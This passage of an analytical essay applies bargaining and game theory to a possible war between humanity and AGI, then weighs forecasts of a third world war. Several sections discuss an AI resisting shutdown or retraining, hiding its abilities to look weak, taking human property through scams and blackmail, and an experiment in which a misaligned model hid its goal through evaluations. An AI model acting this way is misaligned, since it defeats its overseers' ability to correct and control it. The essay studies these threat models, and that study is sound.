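Goldstein uses the same bargaining model but is much less hopeful. He worries, among other things, that people and AI would disagree about their odds of winning. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who replied to Barnett, gives an example in which the AI side is 99 percent sure of winning and humans think they have a 50 percent chance. If each side demands what it expects to get from a war, their demands add up to 149 percent of whatever the war would leave intact. A settlement can satisfy both only if the war would destroy at least a third of what is at stake.

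The odds would be hard to estimate for many reasons. An AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought such a war, and it might be mostly about control of networks, where old estimates of military strength mean little. Disease would not harm software, which might decide in a fraction of a second what takes a general an hour. Even developers understand little of how AI systems work inside, and the systems often behave unexpectedly in situations unlike their training.

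Goldstein recognises that both sides might share this uncertainty and arrive at similar odds of winning. He expects them to differ, though, because they would analyse information differently, each might bluff, and many people would underestimate AI. A leader who thought of AI as a mere tool might put humanity's chance of winning at 100 percent. If a war would destroy 20 percent of what was at stake, that leader would offer the AI at most 20 percent of it, and an AI that thought it had more than a 25 percent chance of winning would expect to get more by fighting.

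Barnett answers that people already misjudge wars against each other, yet most of them live in peace. He sees no reason why replacing one irrational side with a more rational one should make war more likely. Dai replies, in the discussion of *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, that people can judge their chances in human wars from a long record of them, but would have no such record for a war with AI. Barnett accepts there that a war is plausible, putting the chance at perhaps more than 10 percent, but denies that it is the default.

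If people misjudged what an AI system could do, it could try to correct them by demonstrating its abilities, though some would be harder to demonstrate than others. A system that revealed a way to break into power stations would lose that advantage once engineers fixed the flaw, so it would have a reason to keep its best methods secret. AI can also misjudge its opponents, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

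### Bargains that would change who is stronger

Even if the two sides agreed on the odds, the odds would keep changing. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to grow stronger. Language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. Some of their abilities have appeared suddenly once developers used enough computing power. AI can also help build better AI, so each improvement might arrive faster than the last.

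Smooth growth is the least dangerous kind for AI, as it is for states. Sudden new abilities would be worse, but they may be less common than they seemed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these apparent jumps came from tests that gave no credit for partly correct answers. AI that improves AI seems the most worrying, since it could speed up many abilities at once.

As the declining side, humanity would have a motive for preventive war, and for a while it could act on it easily by switching a system off. The AI would have a reason to wait. According to The Debrief, Goldstein thinks conflict becomes rational for AGIs once they control enough resources that their chance of success outweighs the advantage people have from designing them to be shut down. A system that understood this would want to look weak in the meantime, which would make the odds even harder to estimate.

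Some bargains would change which side was stronger. Goldstein's examples are bargains over an AI system's right to improve itself and over an off-switch. Both resemble Stalin's 1939 demand for Finnish islands, which mattered mainly because gaining the islands would have let him demand more.

Suppose an AI system has a 30 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of what is at stake. If people gave up their off-switch, its chance would rise to 60 percent. People can expect 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 of the original stakes from fighting now. After giving up the switch, they could keep at most 1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.46, because the AI could expect the rest from fighting, so they would rather fight now. Suppose instead that people demand a better switch, which would cut the AI's chance to 5 percent. The AI can expect 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from fighting now but could keep at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 =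 0.145 after accepting the new switch, so it would rather fight now too. The two sides could settle if the existing switch stayed in place, but neither would accept a large change in the other's favor.

Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would allow a limited shift in power. That seems too pessimistic. Developers could allow improvements in small steps and inspect each one, and in this example people could safely accept any step that moved the odds by less than about 11 percentage points. An off-switch is harder to compromise on, because if it reached only 99 percent of a system's copies, the remaining 1 percent could make more.

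### Limiting a war that had started

Two sides that go to war may still limit it, as the United States and China did in Korea. Goldstein thinks this would be harder with AI. His argument relies on the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people can coordinate without talking if one answer stands out. For example, people who win a prize only if they all name the same positive number tend to choose 1. Schelling called such answers focal points and thought that limits in war depend on them. A coastline or a ban on poison gas can work as a limit because each side can recognise it and expects the other to respect it.

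Many of these limits also depend on the two sides being alike in some ways. A country may spare its enemy's cities partly to protect its own. An AI side might have no cities, and it might have no civilians either, if any copy could switch from ordinary work to fighting. Its data centres might be inside human cities, where people could hardly attack them without killing other people. Borders and distance would matter less for software that could run anywhere.

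Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a game. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side's follow the same pattern.

| This side's choice | If the other side fights a total war | If the other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

Restraint is best if the other side is restrained, and total war is best if it is not. Suppose a side thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will limit itself. Restraint is then worth 0.4*q* on average, and total war is worth

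0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.2*q*

Restraint is worth more than escalation only if *q* is above one half. Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, so even a rumour that one is about to escalate could make both do so. Focal points help by raising *q*. Two human armies whose states have signed the Geneva Conventions start with some reason to expect restraint from each other, but people and AI would start with almost none.

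The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs Goldstein chose. If the payoff for being the only restrained side were -0.3 instead of 0, each side would need to be more than 80 percent sure that the other would show restraint. The lower payoff may be more realistic for humanity, which could lose everything. If instead the only change were that fighting a total war against a restrained enemy gained 0.1 rather than 0.3, each side would need to be only 25 percent sure.

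Both sides could still have a reason to avoid nuclear war. Goldstein suggests that nuclear weapons may threaten AI no more than other weapons do, but a nuclear war would destroy the power grids and chip factories that AI would probably need.

People could also try to create new limits in advance. Goldstein takes one idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that governments publish "price lists" for attacks. People might announce that they would destroy a particular computing cluster for each city that AI destroyed. But the two losses would not be equal, because the AI would lose computing power and might still have copies of every system elsewhere. Goldstein also suggests giving AI its own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. The territory would give AI something to lose, but it would also shift power to AI by giving it a base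 that people could not easily inspect or shut down.

### A game in which both sides attack

In the limited-war game, trust is enough to restrain both sides. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a worse situation, in which each side does best by attacking even if it is certain the other will not.

Their argument starts from current law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it, and the company may change or delete it at will. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent and a replacement's would overlap by 80 percent, the company has a strong reason to replace it. The system would then have a reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals after deletion. If it resisted, the police or the army would probably side with the company. The company would get most of the benefit of the shutdown, while everyone would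 share the risk of retaliation.

Salib and Goldstein use "attack" for any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining a system counts as a human attack. They assume that each side would aim for permanent victory, because an enemy that recovered could strike back. Each side's other option is to ignore the opponent. The table again shows one side's payoffs.

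| This side's choice | If the other side attacks | If the other side ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get from peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs would produce a different game. The result depends on victory being worth more than peace. If a successful attack were worth 2,900 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the winner would inherit a ruined economy, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it.

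Totschnig also thinks an AGI might attack people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. He argues that the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, have neglected this possibility. They mostly worry that an AGI would pursue its assigned objective in a harmful way that nobody anticipated, so they look for ways to keep it under control. Totschnig thinks these efforts could bring about the catastrophe they are meant to prevent, because trying to control an AGI gives it more reason to fear people.

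Whether controls make war more likely depends on how well they work. Suppose a system without controls has a 10 percent chance of attacking. Suppose also that controls prevent an attack 70 percent of the time, but that when they fail, the system regards people as enemies and attacks half the time. The chance of an attack is then 15 percent, higher than without controls. If the controls worked 90 percent of the time, the chance would be 5 percent. Totschnig's argument is therefore strongest against weak controls on powerful systems. It gives little reason to leave today's systems uncontrolled, since people can still switch them off.

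The threat of punishment would not solve the problem either. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to fear from a court. They also consider giving AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting companies make them work. In their example, an obedient system would get a payoff of 1,500, compared with the 1,000 it could expect from mutual war. Humans would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 if they left the system alone. This arrangement would be stable only while people kept exploiting the system. If they became kinder and left it alone, it could gain 5,000 by attacking.

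The arrangement is also fragile. It has to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to share. There is enough if a one-sided victory is worth 5,000, but no division works if it is worth 3,999, even though the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma. An AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep a promise that cost them money every year, especially if they thought the AI was becoming dangerous.

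### Whether trade would make peace worth more

Salib and Goldstein propose instead to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. A treaty in which humanity and AI promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because the victim of a breach would not survive to sue. Courts can enforce contracts for ordinary goods and services because less is at stake. People might, for example, promise an AI system computing time in exchange for a cancer treatment.

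An ordinary sale shows the benefit of contracts. A seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who offers 3 for it. Both would gain from the trade, but without enforcement each would do better to take what the other offers and hand over nothing. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. Once a court can make a cheat pay damages, both prefer to keep the bargain. Many such deals between humanity and the system over many years would add up to far more than either could seize in a war.

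A simple extension of the attack game shows how much trade this would take. Let *V* be the value to each side of all future trade, which only mutual peace preserves. Peace is then worth 3,000 + *V* instead of 3,000, and the other payoffs stay the same. If *V* is below 2,000, attacking is still best whatever the other side does. Above 2,000, each side prefers peace if the probability that the other will keep it is greater than

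1,000 ÷ (*V* − 1,000)

Each side has to be more than 50 percent sure of the other when trade is worth 3,000, but 10 percent is enough when it is worth 11,000. In this version, trade can greatly reduce the need for trust but does not remove it. A record of honoured contracts would give each side some reason to trust the other.

The value of trade also depends on how long it will last. Suppose trade is worth 150 a year to each side, and each values next year's trade at 95 percent of this year's. If trade continues forever, it is worth 3,000. If the AI expects to need nothing from people after ten years, it is worth only about 1,200, and attacking is again the AI's best option. Trade would have to last more than 21 years to be worth 2,000. The same concern appears in Dale Copeland's theory about states.

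Salib and Goldstein think people would have something to sell for a long time, even if AI became better at every task. Suppose an hour of computing time earns an AI system $1,000 in research, and the system could do a company's accounts in that hour. A person who needs ten hours and charges $20 an hour would do the accounts for $200. The AI would gain by hiring the person, even though it works ten times faster. Economists call this comparative advantage.

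This argument shows that some trade would remain profitable, but not that people could live on what they earned. If computing became so cheap that the AI could do the accounts for $5, it would pay the person at most 50 cents an hour. Trade would also stop being a reason for peace if the AI were strong enough to take what it wanted and the land and energy that keep the person alive were worth more to it than the person's work.

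Dai expects people to become almost pure consumers, and points out that societies have often killed or dispossessed such groups, as communist governments did with landlords. He thinks even if people agreed to peace, AI would probably take their property before long, all at once or gradually through scams, persuasion and blackmail. A settlement could therefore prevent a war and still lead to the disempowerment that Dung predicts.

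### Whether the remedies would work

Goldstein recommends better tests of AI's military abilities, more research into the inner workings of AI systems, and war games that include AI. He also wants AI systems to analyse information much as people do, so that the two sides would arrive at similar odds. He also suggests building AI systems that think very differently from one another, so that they would struggle to unite. These last two aims conflict, since systems that all reasoned like people would also reason like each other.

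Better measurement would help only with disagreements about the odds of winning. An accurate test that showed AI was about to overtake humanity would give people a stronger reason to attack at once. A system might also hide its abilities or goals during a test. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately created a misaligned version of its Claude model, which planned to hide its true goal until it had passed every evaluation.

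Limiting the growth of AI addresses the power shift more directly. Goldstein would restrict how fast AI systems can improve and stop them from improving other AI systems. Some progress could continue, since slow growth gives the two sides time to renegotiate. But every leading developer would have to respect the limit, and the American and Chinese governments are far from agreeing on one. It would also have to come early, because imposing it on AI systems strong enough to resist would lead to the same kind of dispute as over the off-switch.

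Giving AI systems legal rights could speed up the shift in power. Suppose they start with 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. They would own half of everything in about 20 years, without breaking any law. Goldstein himself says that control of resources could eventually make a war worthwhile for them.

Salib and Goldstein say their proposal avoids the danger of a power shift because trade makes both sides richer. This does not follow from the bargaining model, in which a sudden power shift can cause a war even though peace always leaves more to share. Trade helps by increasing what a war would destroy. If trade made up half of everything the two sides would have in peace, no shift in power could make a war worth starting. If it made up only 5 percent and a war would destroy nothing else, a sudden shift of just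 over 5 percentage points would be enough.

Property also makes milder punishments possible. In HKU Bulletin's *Does AI Have a Mind?*, Goldstein argues that property and contract rights would give AI systems "skin in the game", so that people could control them indirectly. A court could fine a system instead of deleting it, and the system would have a reason to obey so that it could keep the rest of its property. But fines work only while someone has the power to collect them, so this would work best while AI was still fairly weak.

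Goldstein would also let AI systems take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He hopes that the peace between democracies would extend to them, and that AI citizens would feel more loyalty to their country than to other AI systems. But software can copy itself, so a democracy would have to decide how to count the copies' votes. If every copy had a vote, AI could outnumber human voters, but if all the copies of a model shared one vote, AI would have almost no influence and little reason to accept the result. That decision would be another dispute over future power.

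### More than two sides

All these games have two players, but nobody could sign a settlement for all of humanity. Some countries might enforce contracts with AI systems while others ignored them, and one company might keep its promises while another deleted its models. An AI system would have to worry about the least reliable of them. If 50 developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of breaking the settlement in a given year, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did. Rival states would also be tempted to make separate deals. A system that feared deletion in the United States might offer its services to China in exchange for protection, and the American government could see that as an attack.

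Salib and Goldstein defend treating AI as one player, at least at first, because copies of the first AGI might share goals and act together, and its success might draw investment away from competitors. But by autumn 2026 several companies had systems of similar ability, which makes a single dominant AGI look less likely.

Barnett expects any war to have people and AI systems on both sides. He argues that taking over the world becomes harder as AI spreads, because a system that tried would face many other capable systems with a stake in stopping it. This makes an attack by one system less attractive, but it protects people only if the other systems benefit from human property and laws. Those systems might instead agree among themselves to divide what people own.

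Some goals would also make a settlement hard to reach. An AI system that wanted computing power and cared nothing about people could still trade with them. A system that wanted people dead, or wanted every available source of energy for itself, would gain much less from any bargain that left people alive and supplied with power. It might still keep such a bargain while it needed human workers, but its reason to do so would weaken as machines replaced them.

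## What forecasters expect and how far to trust them

Several organisations now ask experts or the public whether a third world war is coming, and a high share answer yes. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that supports America's alliance with Europe, first asked in late 2024. It defined a world war as a multifront conflict among great powers, which is close to the definition used here. *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 percent of the 357 respondents expected such a war by 2035. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), which covers the next survey, reports that more than 40 percent of 447 respondents expected one within ten years.

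A random sample of 447 people would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the two results are effectively the same. The sample was also far from random. According to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, the respondents came from the Council's own network. They probably know more about war than the average person, but many also think about threats for a living. Roughly three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. They included 231 Americans, two people from Taiwan, one Chinese citizen and no Russians, so the survey provides almost no evidence of how experts in China or Russia see the danger.

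Among those who expected a world war, 43 percent thought it would start around Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25 percent in Eastern Europe and 13 percent in the Middle East. They answered in November and December 2025, after the June strikes on Iran's nuclear sites but before the larger war began in February 2026.

The United Nations published more alarming figures in September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026) reports that 36 percent of about 1,300 respondents expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within 12 months, and 76 percent expected this within seven years. The respondents came from 155 countries and included officials, business people and academics. They answered between 19 February and 24 April, so most probably answered after the attack on Iran on 28 February.

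Some accounts leave out the word "effects". Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that 36 percent expect the war itself within a year, and the UN's own web page uses similar wording. But people far from a war can feel its effects, so someone who expected the fighting in the Gulf to raise fuel and food prices around the world could have answered "within a year" without expecting any great powers to fight each other.

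The answer options may also have raised the figures. In the first survey, in 2024, respondents could say that a risk was already harming much of humanity, or choose a period up to "after 2050". The methods annex of the *UN Global Risk Report* lists no "never" option. If the 2026 survey used a similar list, someone who thought a large-scale war would never happen had to choose a date anyway or skip the question. The UN calls the results a snapshot of perceptions rather than a prediction, as allAfrica notes.

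The World Economic Forum's annual survey produces a much lower number because its question is different. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026 Appendix B* (2026) says that each respondent chose, from a list of 33 risks, the one most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. MH&L's *Global Risks in 2026* (2026) reports that 14 percent chose state-based armed conflict. Because each person could choose only one risk, the other 86 percent may also have expected a war.

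In a Politico poll from February 2026, nearly half of Americans thought a third world war was likely within five years. Some of them may have had in mind a much smaller war than the Atlantic Council's definition describes.

A few people have given probabilities. In summer 2024 the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow put the chance of "worldwide warfare" at 20 to 30 percent, and thought the danger would be greatest over the next one to three years. Stephen Clare, who studied the subject for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated in 2023 that great powers had a 30 to 40 percent chance of fighting each other before 2050. He gave a third world war a 10 percent chance over the same period, which implies that a quarter to a third of great-power wars would become world wars. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers earn points for accurate forecasts, the typical estimate for a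 third world war before 2050 was around 20 percent in the early 2020s.

### Shares, probabilities and annual hazards

The share of people who expect a war is not the probability of one. If 100 experts each put the chance of a world war at 45 percent, all of them might answer no when asked whether they expect one, because each thinks it slightly less likely than not. If 40 of them instead put the chance at 55 percent and the other 60 put it at 10 percent, 40 percent would answer yes. The group would look more worried in the survey, even though its average estimate would have fallen from 45 percent to 28 percent.

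If people answer yes only when they think the chance is above one half, 40 percent answering yes is compatible with an average estimate anywhere between 20 and 70 percent. The Atlantic Council's result therefore shows that many people in its network consider a world war likely, but it does not show the network's average estimate.

The forecasts also cover different events. Clare would count a month of fighting at sea between the United States and China as a great-power war, but the Atlantic Council would not count it as a world war unless it spread to other fronts. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would affect a significant share of humanity, but neither Clare nor the Council would count it under most lists of great powers.

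Differences in the time covered are easier to remove. If *P* is the probability of a war within *n* years, and the risk is the same every year, the annual hazard is

h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The table applies this to each forecast. For the surveys, it uses the share of respondents as if it were a probability. The figure for Zelikow is based on the assumption that his estimate covers three years.

| Forecast | Event | Years covered | Figure | Annual hazard |
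|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN survey, 2026 | Effects of a large-scale war | 1 | 36% of respondents | 36% |
| UN survey, 2026 | Effects of a large-scale war | 7 | 76% of respondents | 18% |
| Politico poll, 2026 | World war | 5 | Nearly half of Americans | About 12% |
| Zelikow, 2024 | Worldwide warfare | 3 | 20–30% probability | 7–11% |
| Aylward and colleagues, 2026 | World war | 10 | Over 40% of respondents | 5% |
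| Clare, 2023 | Great-power war | 27 | 30–40% probability | 1.3–1.9% |
| Metaculus, early 2020s | World war | About 27 | Around 20% probability | 0.8% |
| Clare, 2023 | World war | 27 | 10% probability | 0.4% |

If the two UN figures are probabilities, they do not fit a constant yearly risk. A 36 percent risk every year would compound to 96 percent over seven years, not 76. Respondents may have thought the danger would be greatest in the first year, but the figures more likely show only what share of them picked each date.

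The Atlantic Council's figure is also high compared with the historical record. At an annual risk of 2 percent, the chance of at least one great-power war in ten years is 18 percent. The earlier calculation, which gave a 77 percent probability to a lower annual risk of 0.5 percent, implies about 8 percent over ten years. If the annual risk had been 5 percent since 1945, the chance of reaching 2026 without a great-power war would have been less than 2 percent. Someone who accepts 5 percent therefore has to believe that the world is now much more dangerous than it was on average during the Cold War.

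That is possible, since Taiwan, the end of arms control and competition over AI could all have raised the risk. But Clare's estimate of 1.3 to 1.9 percent fits the record much better. It is also more useful than a survey with a larger sample, because it gives a probability for a reasonably clear event. Braumoeller's estimate of 13 percent per century works out to only 0.14 percent a year, but it is for a far larger war, one with more battle deaths than 1 percent of the world's population.

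The Atlantic Council's results on nuclear use are another reason not to rely on its surveys for exact odds. In the first survey, 48 percent of respondents expected someone to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. A year later only 22 percent did, although the share expecting a world war had hardly changed. No event in 2025 obviously made nuclear use half as likely. The Council says some of its questions differ slightly from year to year, so a change in wording may explain part of the drop, and a different mix of respondents may explain some of the rest.

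In the second survey, more than 40 percent of respondents expected a world war but only 22 percent expected any use of nuclear weapons, so at least 45 percent of those who expected a world war must have thought it would stay conventional. They apparently believe that great powers could fight on several fronts without using nuclear weapons, which has never happened.

### How earlier predictions turned out

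In late 2024, more than a third of the experts the Atlantic Council surveyed expected Israel and Iran to fight a direct war by 2035, but most did not. The war began in June 2025, about six months after the survey, so the majority had underestimated this risk.

Their expectations about China may be wrong in the other direction. In the 2026 edition, 58 percent of respondents expected China to be the world's leading economic power by 2036. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, who work on international economics at the Council, replied that they were "very likely wrong" and that China would not overtake the United States until 2041 even if both kept growing at their 2025 rates. So it would be a mistake to correct the surveys by assuming that experts always exaggerate.

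Predictions of lasting peace have a poor record. In 1857 the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that war was steadily declining as knowledge spread. He credited gunpowder, which had made fighting a job for professionals; economists, who had shown that nations gain from each other's prosperity; and steam travel, which brought people into contact. The Crimean War had ended only the year before, but he blamed it on Russia and Turkey, which he considered the least civilised powers in Europe.

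Over the next fourteen years France fought Austria, Prussia fought Austria and then France, and the American Civil War killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The European great powers then stayed at peace with each other until 1914. Buckle would have seemed foolish in 1871, perceptive in 1910 and foolish again in 1916. The outbreak of war counted more heavily against his claim than against Norman Angell's, which was only that war was futile.

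Predictions of war have often failed too, especially during the Cold War. The British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that it was certain some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, one of the most influential scholars of international politics, thought the world was moving inescapably towards a nuclear war. Both men expressed far more confidence than their evidence justified. If Snow had put the chance at 30 percent, ten years without such an explosion would not have shown that he was wrong.

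The Dutch researcher Ingo Piepers used Levy's data on great-power wars since 1495 to argue that tension builds up in the international system until a systemic war releases it. Such a war reorganises relations among the great powers, and he expected the next one around 2020. No great powers had fought each other directly by December 2026, so his date seems to have been wrong. Russia invaded Ukraine only two years after his date, but counting that war would mean weakening the prediction after the fact. There have been so few systemic wars that many patterns can fit the past ones and still fail to predict the next.

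Some long-range predictions have succeeded. In 1887 Friedrich Engels, who had written *The Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx, predicted that Germany's next war would be a world war in which eight to ten million soldiers would fight. He also expected famine, disease and the fall of many monarchies. The First World War was even larger, but he was largely right about its consequences. He gave no date, which would have been much harder to predict, so his readers could not have known whether to expect the war in 1890 or 1930.

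Famous predictions cannot show how accurate forecasters usually are, because people remember the most striking successes and failures. To measure typical accuracy, researchers have to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

### What research on forecasting has found

From the 1980s to the early 2000s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared tens of thousands of political forecasts by 284 experts with what happened. On average, the experts did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue. Their accuracy fell the further ahead they looked, and was close to chance at about five years.

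In a later tournament, which an American intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015, some amateurs did much better. Tetlock calls the best of them superforecasters. They tended to start from how often similar events had happened, then adjust in small steps as news came in. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, so their success is only weak evidence that forecasts for 2050 will be accurate.

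Tetlock and several colleagues also examined forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than other educated people at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. A likely reason is that a nuclear programme takes many years and leaves signs along the way, while leaders' decisions over a few weeks can start a war. In this respect a great-power war is more like a border change. Experts may see the conditions for one building up without being able to say when, or whether, it will happen.

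Forecasters also find it hard to learn from experience when events are rare. Someone who gives rain a 5 percent chance on 200 different days can check whether it rained on about ten of them. Someone who gives a great-power war a 5 percent chance each year would need 200 years to do the same. If a second forecaster says 0.5 percent, ten years without a war would be only 1.6 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. The record would favour the second by 20 to 1 only after about 65 years without a war, which is probably longer than either forecaster would live.

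Websites such as Metaculus can partly avoid this problem by scoring people on many short-term questions, such as whether a ceasefire will last until June. A good record on those is a reason to take someone's long-range forecasts more seriously. But predicting the next few months of a known conflict may require different knowledge from predicting whether a new one will break out in twenty years. Forecasters also have less incentive to be accurate about a world war, because anyone who puts the chance too low will lose points only after the war has started, when points will matter little to them.

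People are also bad at telling small probabilities apart. A forecaster may feel equally unsure about annual risks of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, but over a century the first gives a 63 percent chance of war and the second a 10 percent chance. So the second digit in any of these forecasts means very little. The difference between Clare's 1.3 and 1.9 percent is smaller than the uncertainty about either number.

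The forecasts are probably most useful for seeing where informed people depart from the historical rate and asking why. In the Atlantic Council's 2025 survey, 62 percent of those who expected both a world divided into American and Chinese blocs and a formal alliance between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea also expected a world war, compared with 33 percent of everyone else. Readers can watch for those two developments, though the survey does not show that blocs cause wars. Russia and Iran have since avoided promising to fight for each other, which gives people who expected both developments a reason to lower their estimate of the risk of war.

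### Forecasts of a war with an AGI

Forecasters estimating the chance of a great-power war can start from how often such wars have happened. They have no base rate for a war between humanity and an AGI, because there has never been an AGI. The years without such a war are therefore not evidence that it is unlikely, just as the years before 1945 are not evidence of whether nuclear deterrence works.

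A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows the difference. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* years, the rule puts its chance in the next year at

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no great-power wars in 81 years, the rule gives a probability of 1 in 83, or 1.2 percent. For a war with an AGI, *k* and *n* are both zero, so the rule gives one half. That number isn't credible, because it is based on the rule alone, without any observations.

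Forecasters could borrow a base rate from similar cases, but their choice of cases would largely determine the estimate. Twelve of Allison's sixteen cases of a rising power ended in war, which suggests 75 percent. But most pairs of states have never fought a war with each other. Which comparison people prefer will depend on whether they expect an AGI to behave like a rising great power or a trading partner.

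Another method is to multiply the chances of each step. For a war to happen, someone must build an AGI, its goals must conflict with people's, the two sides must be close enough in power to fight, and they must fail to settle. Surveys can help a little with the first step. In the Atlantic Council's 2026 edition, 58 percent of respondents expected an AGI by 2036, under a demanding definition that required matching people at any task. If we treat that as a probability and guess a 30 percent chance for each of the other three steps, the chance of war is 1.6 percent. Doubling those three guesses to 60 percent makes it eight times as large, about 12.5 percent.

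Evidence can still improve some of these guesses. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend, and tests can measure how well they plan. But no experiment has shown how often an AGI would accept a settlement. Matthew Barnett puts the chance of war at perhaps more than 10 percent, based on his arguments about trade and bargaining.

When forecasts rest on argument, people can hear the same arguments and still disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and specialists how likely various disasters were to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. For nuclear weapons, the typical superforecaster said 4 percent and the typical specialist 8 percent. For AI, they said about 2 percent and 12 percent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others, and neither changed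 its mind much.
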